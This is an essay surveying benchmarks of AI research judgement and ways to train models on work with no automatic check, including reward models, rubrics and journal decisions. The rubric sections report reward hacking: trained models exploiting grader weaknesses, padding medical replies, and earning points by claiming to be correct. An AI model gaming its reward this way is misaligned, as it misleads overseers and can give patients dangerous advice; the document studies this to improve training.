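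GDPval also leaves out much of the work that is hardest to put into words. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people, and supplied all the relevant background in the instructions. In real jobs, finding out what the client needs is often a large part of the work. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out where to look and how to present the result. Matching professionals on GDPval therefore means matching them on tasks that somebody has already defined clearly, and is little evidence of the judgement needed to define them.

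The graders also see only a finished piece of work, and they don't have to correct it or live with the consequences. Epoch AI gives an example from its own newsletter. One of the newsletter's writers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about a forecasting survey, and the first draft left out some of the survey questions. The writer sent about forty comments over two rounds, and the model added the missing graphs and links but introduced new mistakes. The result was readable, but the writer would rather have started from scratch than fix so many small errors.

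## Experiments on research judgement

The tasks in GDPval were already defined, but a large part of skill in research is deciding what the task should be. Researchers pick a problem, design relevant experiments and interpret the results. People call this research taste, and between August and November 2026 several groups tried to measure it in AI models. One group found that the best model used its computing time more efficiently than the best human experts, while another found that most models did no better than guessing. The groups tested different parts of research taste and took their correct answers from different sources.

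### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model plans experiments once someone else has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks typical of AI development and kept them secret so that no model could train on them, but they published the instructions for an unused ninth. In that task, the researcher has about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million of them for training a small language model. The score is how well the small model predicts unseen text, averaged over the languages. Zulu counts as much as Chinese, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher therefore has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages and how strictly to filter the Chinese ones.

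The model taking the test describes an experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs it and reports the result. This separates judgement from programming skill. Each run could use 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. After 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the subject, the experts did the tasks through the same coding model and under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

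To compare two runs, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the weaker one and ask how much computing each run needed to reach it:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's, using the full 40-hour budget for whichever run scored lower. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

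Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The interval for Opus 5.5 is wide because a model's multipliers often differ by a factor of ten or more between tasks, and Opus 5.5 completed only seven tasks after refusing one. Jaffe and Sherburn say they trust the trend more than any single model's figure. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because it sets a model's average over six attempts against the best human attempt. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

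The trend depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Final scores relative to the expert's, with no adjustment for how much compute the model used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and didn't speed up.

Both figures describe the same runs, and they can differ this much because progress slows within a run. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes on 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that finishes on 1.0 has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% better score doubles the multiplier. A laboratory short of computing time should care about the multiplier, while one that wants a result nobody has achieved should probably care more about the score.

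Models were also still worse than the experts at one skill in the definition, reading results. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. A model can evidently read its results carelessly and still get a competitive score, at least when experiments require few resources and the scoring has little noise.

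Models have also improved more slowly at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score won't change and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

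### When somebody else supplies the score

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures how well a model optimises a number. The researcher proposes a change, sees a score, and proposes another, so patient trial and error could do well without anything a scientist would call taste. Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. They deliberately made the tasks easy to verify, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and nobody has to choose a problem worth solving.

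They also looked for original ideas among the models' attempts. Another model sorted 540 final submissions by whether they followed an existing recipe, combined existing parts, changed a part or invented one. It found no inventions, but the human experts didn't invent anything either. About 20% of their submissions followed a recipe, 72% combined existing parts and 8% changed one. The tasks may not have required inventions, in which case the results don't support the objection, because they can't show whether models are worse at inventing than people.

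In a better test, on four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and removed the data the models would normally have used to check their progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The lower figures are also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores.

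Opus 5.0 built its own test, often from public data that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data as a test, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing a good proxy is part of a researcher's judgement, so the objection is only partly right. Still, the models had a score to look for, and in much research nobody has decided what the score should be.

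The forum post *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) distinguishes two questions a researcher needs to answer. The first is whether a gain in a small experiment will hold at full scale, which later experiments can check. The second is whether the full-scale measure reflects what people wanted, which is much harder to check. TasteVal tests neither directly, because its tasks are small and come with measures already chosen.

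Forecasts depend heavily on how fast the second kind of judgement improves. In ronbodkin's model, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027 if both kinds improve equally fast, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of the speed. The slower rate is an assumption. But Jaffe and Sherburn also assume, when they put their trend into an existing forecast, that the parts of research taste they didn't measure improve as fast as the part they did.

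### Better designs for weaker questions

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares AI research proposals with the published work of James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who once supervised Hall. In their test, SnyderBench, Hall and Myers gave 19 models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and asked each model 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics.

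Doctoral candidates and AI models then compared each AI proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach us more about something important if nobody knew the answer yet.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the models OpenAI and Anthropic released from January 2026 onwards did better than Snyder on design. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which is weak evidence because the two groups may differ in other ways. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which some accident or rule determines who is affected. But even the newest models mostly lost to Snyder on the importance of the question.

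The result on design may overstate the models' ability. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and published papers report completed studies, whereas a proposal can rely on data that turn out to be missing or on a natural experiment that proves invalid on examination. The result on questions may understate the models' ability, because Hall and Myers chose highly cited papers, whose questions other political scientists had already found interesting.

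The bigger difficulty is that the human graders showed no consistent agreement about the quality of the questions. Graders can share an overall preference for Snyder's questions without agreeing on which questions are good. Suppose two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 70% of pairs, independently of each other. They will give the same answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), which is the rate expected by chance for two people with that preference.

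Hall and Myers wonder whether a good question in political science is partly a "relational good", Alex Imas's term for something people value because a human made it. This can't easily explain their result, since the graders were not told who had written what. It seems more likely that the graders had different interests, or that doctoral candidates don't yet share whatever standard their seniors have. Showing the same pairs to many established political scientists would help distinguish between these two explanations. If their average verdicts still didn't converge, there would be no standard that a model could fail to meet.

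### Getting safety researchers to agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) faced the same difficulty with proposals for AI safety research and looked for cases on which people do agree. Their benchmark comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test hadn't covered. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal was scored by four researchers, who then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

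Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people who had not been in the same discussion. This matters because members of each NIH panel described earlier came to agree with each other but not with other panels. The table shows how often the researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better, where guessing would give 50%.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
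|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't help overall. The 68% covers only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, and some of it may be luck because it is the highest figure among several small groups. It probably isn't all luck, since agreement also rose when a confident researcher saw a large difference. For proposals written for different questions, agreement was 64% when the scores differed by at least one point and 79% when they differed by at least two. Safety researchers seem to share a standard that can separate very good proposals from poor ones, but it doesn't help them much with proposals closer in quality.

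A language model sorted the disagreements in the recorded discussions by cause. In 37% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, found it confusing, didn't know of earlier work, or was unsure how closely it had to answer the question. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and experiments could eventually settle many of those. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which no experiment can settle. The remaining 19% had other causes. By this count, the lack of a shared standard explains only about a fifth of the disagreement, although the count covers only the reasons that came up in conversation.

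For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and most others were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers would have a margin of error of about 13 points if the pairs were independent, but the real margin is probably wider because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals. Fable 5 is therefore probably worse than the researchers at matching these preferences, but the benchmark is too small to rank the models.

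Part of Fable 5's low score comes from one bad habit. On the 74 pairs written for different questions it was right 69% of the time. To average 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18:

(0.60 × 92 − 0.69 × 74) ÷ 18 ≈ 0.23

The models did worse than chance. They tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. That is only about three pairs, so it's weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the gap could close without the models learning anything new about safety research.

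The answers counted as correct are one confident person's opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would produce something useful, and a model that predicted this better than the researchers would lose points where it disagreed with them. The 92 pairs are also much easier than a typical choice between proposals. Most of the pairs that Baig and colleagues left out had no agreed answer, so nobody can say whether a model or a person judged them well.

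### Using later papers as the answer key

One way to avoid relying on anyone's opinion is to wait and see what researchers do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026.

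A language model reduced each proposal and paper to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. The main score is the share of those parts in the human papers that some proposal matched, with rarer matches counting for more. Zhong and colleagues calculated the same score for how well the 2026 papers matched one another, and the models averaged 18% of it. On a similar measure of which earlier papers the proposals cited, they reached 26%.

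Even the human level is low. In machine learning systems, other 2026 papers matched only about 14% of a typical paper's ideas on this weighted measure. Human researchers also had an advantage, since someone writing in the summer of 2026 could read what colleagues had published that spring, while the models had access only to papers through December. If twenty groups respond to the same discovery in March, their papers will resemble one another regardless of the researchers' taste.

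The ranking of the models is another reason to doubt that matching human ideas measures research taste. In machine learning systems, when the models had no assigned topic, Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched 4.3% of the human ideas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in July 2026, matched 0.9%. The older model is unlikely to have nearly five times as much research taste. It may have scored higher because vague proposals are easier to match than specific ones, or because newer models propose ideas less like what everyone else is doing.

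A match also doesn't show that an idea is good, because a whole field can follow a fashion. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes a similar benchmark, in which a model makes five forecasts for a topic and scores when a later paper fits one of them. The paper explicitly excludes an idea's scientific value from what the benchmark measures.

To address this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success. The AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so they were probably weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. This is the study's best evidence that the models' low scores reflect a real weakness. It isn't conclusive, because the experts had already seen which directions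 their field took in 2026 and may find those directions more promising for that reason.

In IdeaTaste, the models matched human papers much more often on the problem and the motivation than on the approach and the plan. Hall and Myers found nearly the reverse in SnyderBench, where the models proposed good designs for weaker questions. But SnyderBench's graders could approve a design that no political scientist had ever used, whereas IdeaTaste gives credit only for an approach that somebody later published. A problem can have dozens of sensible approaches, so a good proposal can easily match none of the published ones. The two studies also tested different models, with SnyderBench including Fable 5.2, one of the strongest available, while several of the six models in IdeaTaste were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

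Judging ideas by their novelty can reverse the result again. A survey called *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a comparison in which AI proposals scored higher than human ones for novelty and did not differ significantly in feasibility. The AI system could generate many ideas and select from them, while each person contributed one. An idea that nobody else is working on scores well for novelty but badly in IdeaTaste. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Si and colleagues in which expert judges initially rated model ideas higher, but the advantage narrowed once people carried the ideas out. Carrying out a proposal is expensive, but it is a more direct test of whether the proposal was good than measuring its novelty or popularity.

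### Judging the argument instead of the answer

Some research questions can't be settled by experiment. Philosophers, for example, have argued for decades about how a rational agent should choose when someone has already predicted the choice. They may still agree that a particular objection misses the point. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) used this kind of agreement to build the benchmark described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They built it at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, in collaboration with Anthropic.

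The index combines three tests. The main one counts for 60% and has 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts on subjects such as philosophy and the risks of AI. Each model rates the arguments, and its score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and those of human experts. Epoch AI reports that the experts used a rubric covering seven qualities, including whether an argument is correct and how central it is to the position.

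The other two tests, which count for 20% each, don't depend on anyone's ratings. One checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example that it never assigns a higher probability to two claims both being true than to either one being true. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, with an answer key.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of about two points. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect model would score about 91, because noise in the human ratings would limit even the best possible judge to about 85 on the main test (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect the main test to stop distinguishing the best models around August 2027.

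Models do best on questions with an answer key. Fable 5 got 98% of the decision theory questions right. Models still score well below the maximum on consistency, though a program can check it as easily as a multiple-choice answer, so they don't do best on every verifiable task. Even a perfect consistency score wouldn't show good judgement, because a model could be consistently wrong.

Opus 5 led this index in the same month that it did no better than guessing on the safety proposals in TASTE. The scores are on different scales, but the contrast is still striking because both tests measure how well a model agrees with researchers. One likely reason is that a judge can assess an argument mostly from its text, while the value of a research proposal depends on the results of experiments nobody has run. The standard for arguments may also be more uniform, because one researcher, Emery Cooper,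 rated all but 16 of them. A model that scores badly might therefore be disagreeing with Cooper rather than reasoning badly. But about 50 of the arguments had four to six independent raters, and Cooper and colleagues say that people agreed with one another much better than models agreed with people. This makes bad reasoning the more likely explanation for a low score, at least if researchers outside this circle would rate the arguments the same way.

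METR also included tasks that call for judgement when it updated its measurements of AI in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored these tests and considered none of them useful.

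A missing standard is unlikely to explain the second result, because METR's staff design such tests for a living and know what they need. Their opinion of a design is close to a direct measure of its usefulness to METR. Other organisations might have found some of the designs useful, though, and a score of zero doesn't show whether the models came close. METR's earlier study of pull requests measured this better by estimating how many minutes a person would need to fix each one. The same estimate for these tests would show whether the next generation of models had improved, even if METR still didn't want to use any of the tests they designed.

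## Training AI on work that has no automatic check

METR's researchers could read the tests that the models designed and decide whether to use any. That is enough for an evaluation, but training requires far more judgments. In one medical experiment described below, a small model wrote 512 replies at each of 300 training steps, and each of the 153,600 replies needed a score. When no program can check the work, developers need another source of scores.

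### How a score changes a model

RLVR starts with a model that already succeeds at a task some of the time. The developer gives it a problem, and the model writes a group of attempts, often eight. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A program then scores every attempt, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Such programs include unit tests, proof checkers and database lookups, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In the version that Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, describe, the training procedure compares each attempt with its group:

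advantage = the attempt's reward − the group's average reward

The procedure adjusts the model to make the words in attempts with a positive advantage slightly more likely and the words in the others slightly less likely. A cap on each adjustment stops a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much. Then the model gets new problems, and the cycle repeats hundreds of times.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes get +0.75 and the failures −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that a group of eight contains both results is

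1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 8% when p is 0.01, so very hard problems waste most of the computing time spent on them, as do very easy ones. Developers therefore look for problems of intermediate difficulty. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a system that kept a practice task only if the model in training scored at most 40% on it and a stronger model scored at least 70%.

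The score is the only information the training procedure has about what made an attempt good. It therefore reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes that happened not to matter. The procedure works the same way whether the scores come from a person, a rubric or a coin flip, so what the model learns depends on whether better work gets higher scores.

### Scores from human comparisons

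If a person spent two minutes on each of those 153,600 replies, scoring them would take 5,120 hours. Developers instead ask people to compare a limited number of replies, and then train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict their choices. It gives each reply a number r, usually on the assumption that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives two replies the same score, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If one reply scores a point higher, the chance that a person prefers it is 73%. Once trained, the model can score any number of new replies without further help from people.

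In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 conversation prompts, using a reward model of this kind. The trained model's win rate rose from 4.3% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's replies with a reference model's. The judge may share some of the reward model's preferences. On a second benchmark, which adjusts for the length and formatting of replies, the model won 77.0% of comparisons, against 62.8% for a version trained on mathematics, so longer or better-formatted replies don't fully explain the improvement.

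This method fails when training produces replies that the reward model overrates. The reward model is trained on only a sample of human choices, and its mistakes matter more the longer another model trains against it. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a more reliable "gold" reward model stood in for the human judges. Training against a learned copy of it eventually lowered the gold score. A reward model also learns its human judges' mistakes, such as the preference for longer answers among the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study.

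### Scores from a rubric

With a rubric, the reward is the share of the available points that a grading model awards. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used this method to train a model to write research plans. They used a language model to extract from each published paper a research goal and ten things that a good plan for it should contain. The model in training received only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded its plans against the list, which is easier than writing a plan.

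Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans the model wrote before and after training, with three experts for each of 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and the plans' average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This is good evidence that a rubric can improve work that no program can check, because the experts weren't grading from the rubric.

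The experts also found the trained model's plans worse in some ways, preferring them only 36.4% of the time for feasibility and 43.7% for how clear they were to carry out. The frozen grader did not detect this, and its efficiency scores for the plans rose while a stronger model's fell. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, so their success came partly from stopping training before that point.

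### When the rubric score rises and the work gets worse

A rising rubric score can mislead because the grader applies the rubric badly or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions and had three leading AI models check the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. With a weak grader, all three models rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. Often the reply had supplied only one of the two things a criterion asked for. With a strong grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

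The strong grader did not solve the other problem, which lay in the rubric itself. The three checking models preferred the trained model's medical replies on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. They rated the trained model's replies as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded a reply for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Penalties are harder to write because nobody can list every false or irrelevant thing an answer might add, while the facts it should mention are easy to list.

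Adding up points can give the more dangerous reply a higher score. Suppose a medical rubric has thirty criteria worth one point each, and one of them is telling a patient with an emergency to go to hospital. A reply that gives this advice and meets ten other criteria scores 11, while a reply that omits it but meets twenty others scores 20. Since reminding someone to drink water is much easier than recognising an emergency, training on this score pushes the model toward easy advice.

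*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment with 153,600 replies in which Qwen3-4B was trained on a summed medical rubric. The model's score for covering the listed points rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for getting the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Shortening its answers by 42% didn't help.

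The revised rubric grouped the criteria by stage of care, such as ruling out an emergency. A reply earned credit for a stage only if it met every criterion for that stage and avoided a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8 and slightly improved coverage, but the score was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. An AI model applied the physicians' criteria in all of these tests, so the scores don't directly measure how doctors would rate the replies.

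In some studies, human judges also see less improvement than automatic evaluations show. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a rubric-trained system for writing research reports that did better than a similar system on several automatic evaluations. When people with research experience compared 30 pairs of reports from the two systems, the rubric-trained system won 12, lost 8 and tied 10. If the 20 decided pairs had been coin flips, it would have won at least 12 about a quarter of the time.

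A rubric can also stop producing the differences in score that training needs. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examines one run in which, after 600 steps, all eight replies got full marks on 41.2% of prompts. The model could learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts, though the replies may still have differed in quality. Some replies had gained points by claiming to be correct.

Motwani and colleagues tried to prevent both problems by changing the rubric during training. Their grader compares two stories at a time on a single criterion, so one can beat the other even when both are good. Every 100 steps they add a new criterion, which gets half the weight. Human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the model beat its original version 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed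 rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler version of the idea, leaving out some criteria at random. But neither method will supply a criterion that nobody has thought to write down.

### Learning from what journals accepted

A developer can avoid writing criteria by training a model on decisions that experts have already made. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) did this with academic journals in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers of prestige, took articles published after June 2025, and reduced each one to a short pitch of its research question and theory. Judges then had to work out the tier from the pitch, without seeing the methods, results, authors or journal.

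Gong and colleagues trained their models on older pitches paired with the right tier, making that answer more likely. This method, called *supervised fine-tuning*, doesn't need groups of attempts because the training data includes the answer. For management research, they used 4,479 training examples and 120 test pitches, 30 from each tier.

| Judge of the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
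| Guessing | 25% |
| Eleven frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Best of the eleven, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| 174 junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

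The majority votes exclude ties, which occurred on 17 pitches for the junior researchers and 31 for the editors and board members. The highest score came from Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study. In the other seven fields, the best fine-tuned model's score ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, while leading models without this training scored close to chance. Training three models in each of the eight fields cost about $80 in fees and took 72 hours on a single high-end chip.

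Gong and colleagues suggest that reasoning didn't help because the skill is tacit, so putting it into words makes it worse, as with Polanyi's pianist. They may be right, but reinforcement learning also gets less information from each example than fine-tuning does. Six of the eleven frontier models never put a pitch in the bottom tier, and a model can't be rewarded for an answer it never gives, whereas fine-tuning supplies the answer directly.

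The larger question is whether the fine-tuned models learned to recognise good ideas or the journals' habits. Fine-tuning could have taught them which topics and phrases go with which tier. Gong and colleagues point out that models without fine-tuning did badly even though their training data probably included plenty about which journals are prestigious, but this doesn't rule out that explanation. The fine-tuned models were also right about 95% of the time on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about. That doesn't rule it out either, because a model that had learned a journal's favourite subject would also be confident and right.

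A better test removed most of the theoretical framing and the language about the paper's contribution from the pitches. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had learned more than a style of writing. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so its success had depended heavily on how the full pitches were written.

Much of the advantage of fine-tuning also disappeared when the models only had to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the same model without fine-tuning and between 74.0% and 78.7% for three frontier models. So the frontier models could already predict fairly well which ideas journals prefer. Their errors in assigning tiers came mostly from misjudging where journals draw the lines between them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had put 87% of the pitches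 in one tier.

Standards of quality change over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% and rated about 50% too many pitches exceptional, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. Standards also differ between fields, which may be reasonable. The management version of GPT-4.1 averaged only 37.9% in other fields.

The study can't settle the question because it judged answers only by the journal's tier. An editor who saw promise in an idea from a minor journal was marked wrong. Reviewers had also accepted these papers partly for methods and results that the pitches left out, so a score of 85.5% in psychology is almost suspiciously high for a judgement of the idea alone. I expect some of that score comes from certain subjects appearing mainly in certain journals. Comparing papers on the same subject from different tiers would test this, and checking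 which findings other researchers later reproduced would test quality more directly.

For now, the fine-tuned models are best understood as good predictors of where a paper was published. Gong and colleagues propose using them to sort submissions, with people judging the uncertain ones, and acknowledge that the models may inherit journals' bias against novel work. Using the models' scores as a training reward would be riskier, because a model trained that way could learn to write whatever sounds like recent papers in top journals.

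### Waiting for the real result

A developer could also reward medical advice when the patient recovers, or a research plan when the experiment works. But a training run like the medical one above would need more than 150,000 patients, and many of them would receive bad advice early in training. Goel and colleagues chose rubrics partly because learning by trial and error in medicine is slow and unethical.

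In practice, developers can train a model on outcomes that people have already recorded. Gong and colleagues describe how Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a model's scientific taste on the citation counts of published papers. Gong's group objects that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. A model trained on citations might therefore learn to favour fashionable subjects, as might one trained on journal decisions.

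Records also cover only what people tried, so a model's recommendation to go to trial can't be scored if the case settled. A developer can train another model to predict the missing result, but then the reward is again a prediction, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the predictor's errors.

### Whether skill at checkable work carries over

These substitutes would matter little if training a model on mathematics and code also made it better at everything else. Yin and colleagues tested whether it does by training the same model in different ways, with the same number of prompts each time. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, and AI judges scored the two conversation benchmarks.

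| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, scored by a program | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation scores 45% as much as conversation training did on AlpacaEval, and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. That is a lot of transfer, though some of it may have been easy to achieve because the starting model had not yet learned to behave as an assistant. More checkable data didn't seem to close the gap, since another team's model of the same size had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions and scored almost the same on conversation as the mathematics model. Conversation training, by contrast, improved mathematics scores almost as much as mathematics training did.

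Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that the effect of mathematics training on other tasks depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's average score on four tests that need little reasoning from 45.7 to 53.2, while imitating a stronger model's solutions lowered it to 29.0 or less. But all four tests have answer keys, and more than half of the gain came from one test, on answering questions about a passage. Instruction following barely improved. Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 existing models that were good at mathematics and found that most had failed to carry their gains over to other subjects.

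Training on checkable work can also make a model worse at the less checkable part of the same job. *Aligning Autoresearch* tested programming models with a simulated user who explained and changed the requirements over several messages. After a 27-billion-parameter model trained on single requests with automatic tests, its success rate with this user fell from 34.9% to 27.1%. When it instead trained on whole conversations that ended in the same kind of tests, which it could pass only by listening to the user, the rate rose to 38.5%. A smaller model improved with both methods. Developers may therefore be able to teach some uncheckable skills by making them necessary for passing a check.

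*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that good results on writing and conversation are weak evidence about harder cases. People can tell fairly reliably whether they like a piece of writing, so developers can train on their feedback, and the model's skill may not have come from mathematics. The harder cases are *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The experiments above didn't include such tasks, and it is hard to see how they could have, because measuring the transfer would require someone to know the right answers.

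### What it costs to write the check

Developers could instead make more of the work automatically checkable. Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, argues that this often takes more effort than doing the work. The main example is chip design. A typical processor project has about three engineers writing specifications and validating the design for each designer, a figure Kruer calls anecdotal, and some projects have five. Few people are expert both in a subject and in writing rigorous specifications, and specifications often have to change as the people doing the work discover problems. Pure mathematics is the easiest case, because the statement of a theorem is already a specification.

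The ratio doesn't transfer directly to other work. A company can't edit a faulty chip after making it, so it spends heavily on finding mistakes before manufacture, and some of those engineers are looking for bugs rather than writing down what the chip should do. Whether a check is worth writing also depends on how often the company can reuse it. If a check takes three hours to write and replaces an hour of work each time, it starts to save time overall on the fourth use. It would therefore be worth writing for processing invoices but not for a merger that happens once.

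Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) argue in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* that whether AI replaces workers in an occupation depends partly on whether the wages saved would cover the cost of building an environment where it can practise the work. They had an AI model rate 17,951 job tasks on eight properties that make such practice feasible, and ease of verification was among the lowest-scoring. The same listed task can also be easier to check in one job than in another. For example, a legal secretary's letters mostly follow templates, while a chief executive's may decide the company's strategy.

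The best reply to Kruer is that AI can write the checks too. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system that builds practice tasks for models that operate computers. The system generates the instructions, the starting state and a program to check the result, which must return 0 at the start and 1 when the task is complete. A bad check can meet that requirement, so another stage tries to break the checks and repairs the ones that fail. Rubrics are also getting easier to produce. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts rated 84% of the automatically extracted criteria as necessary for a good plan.

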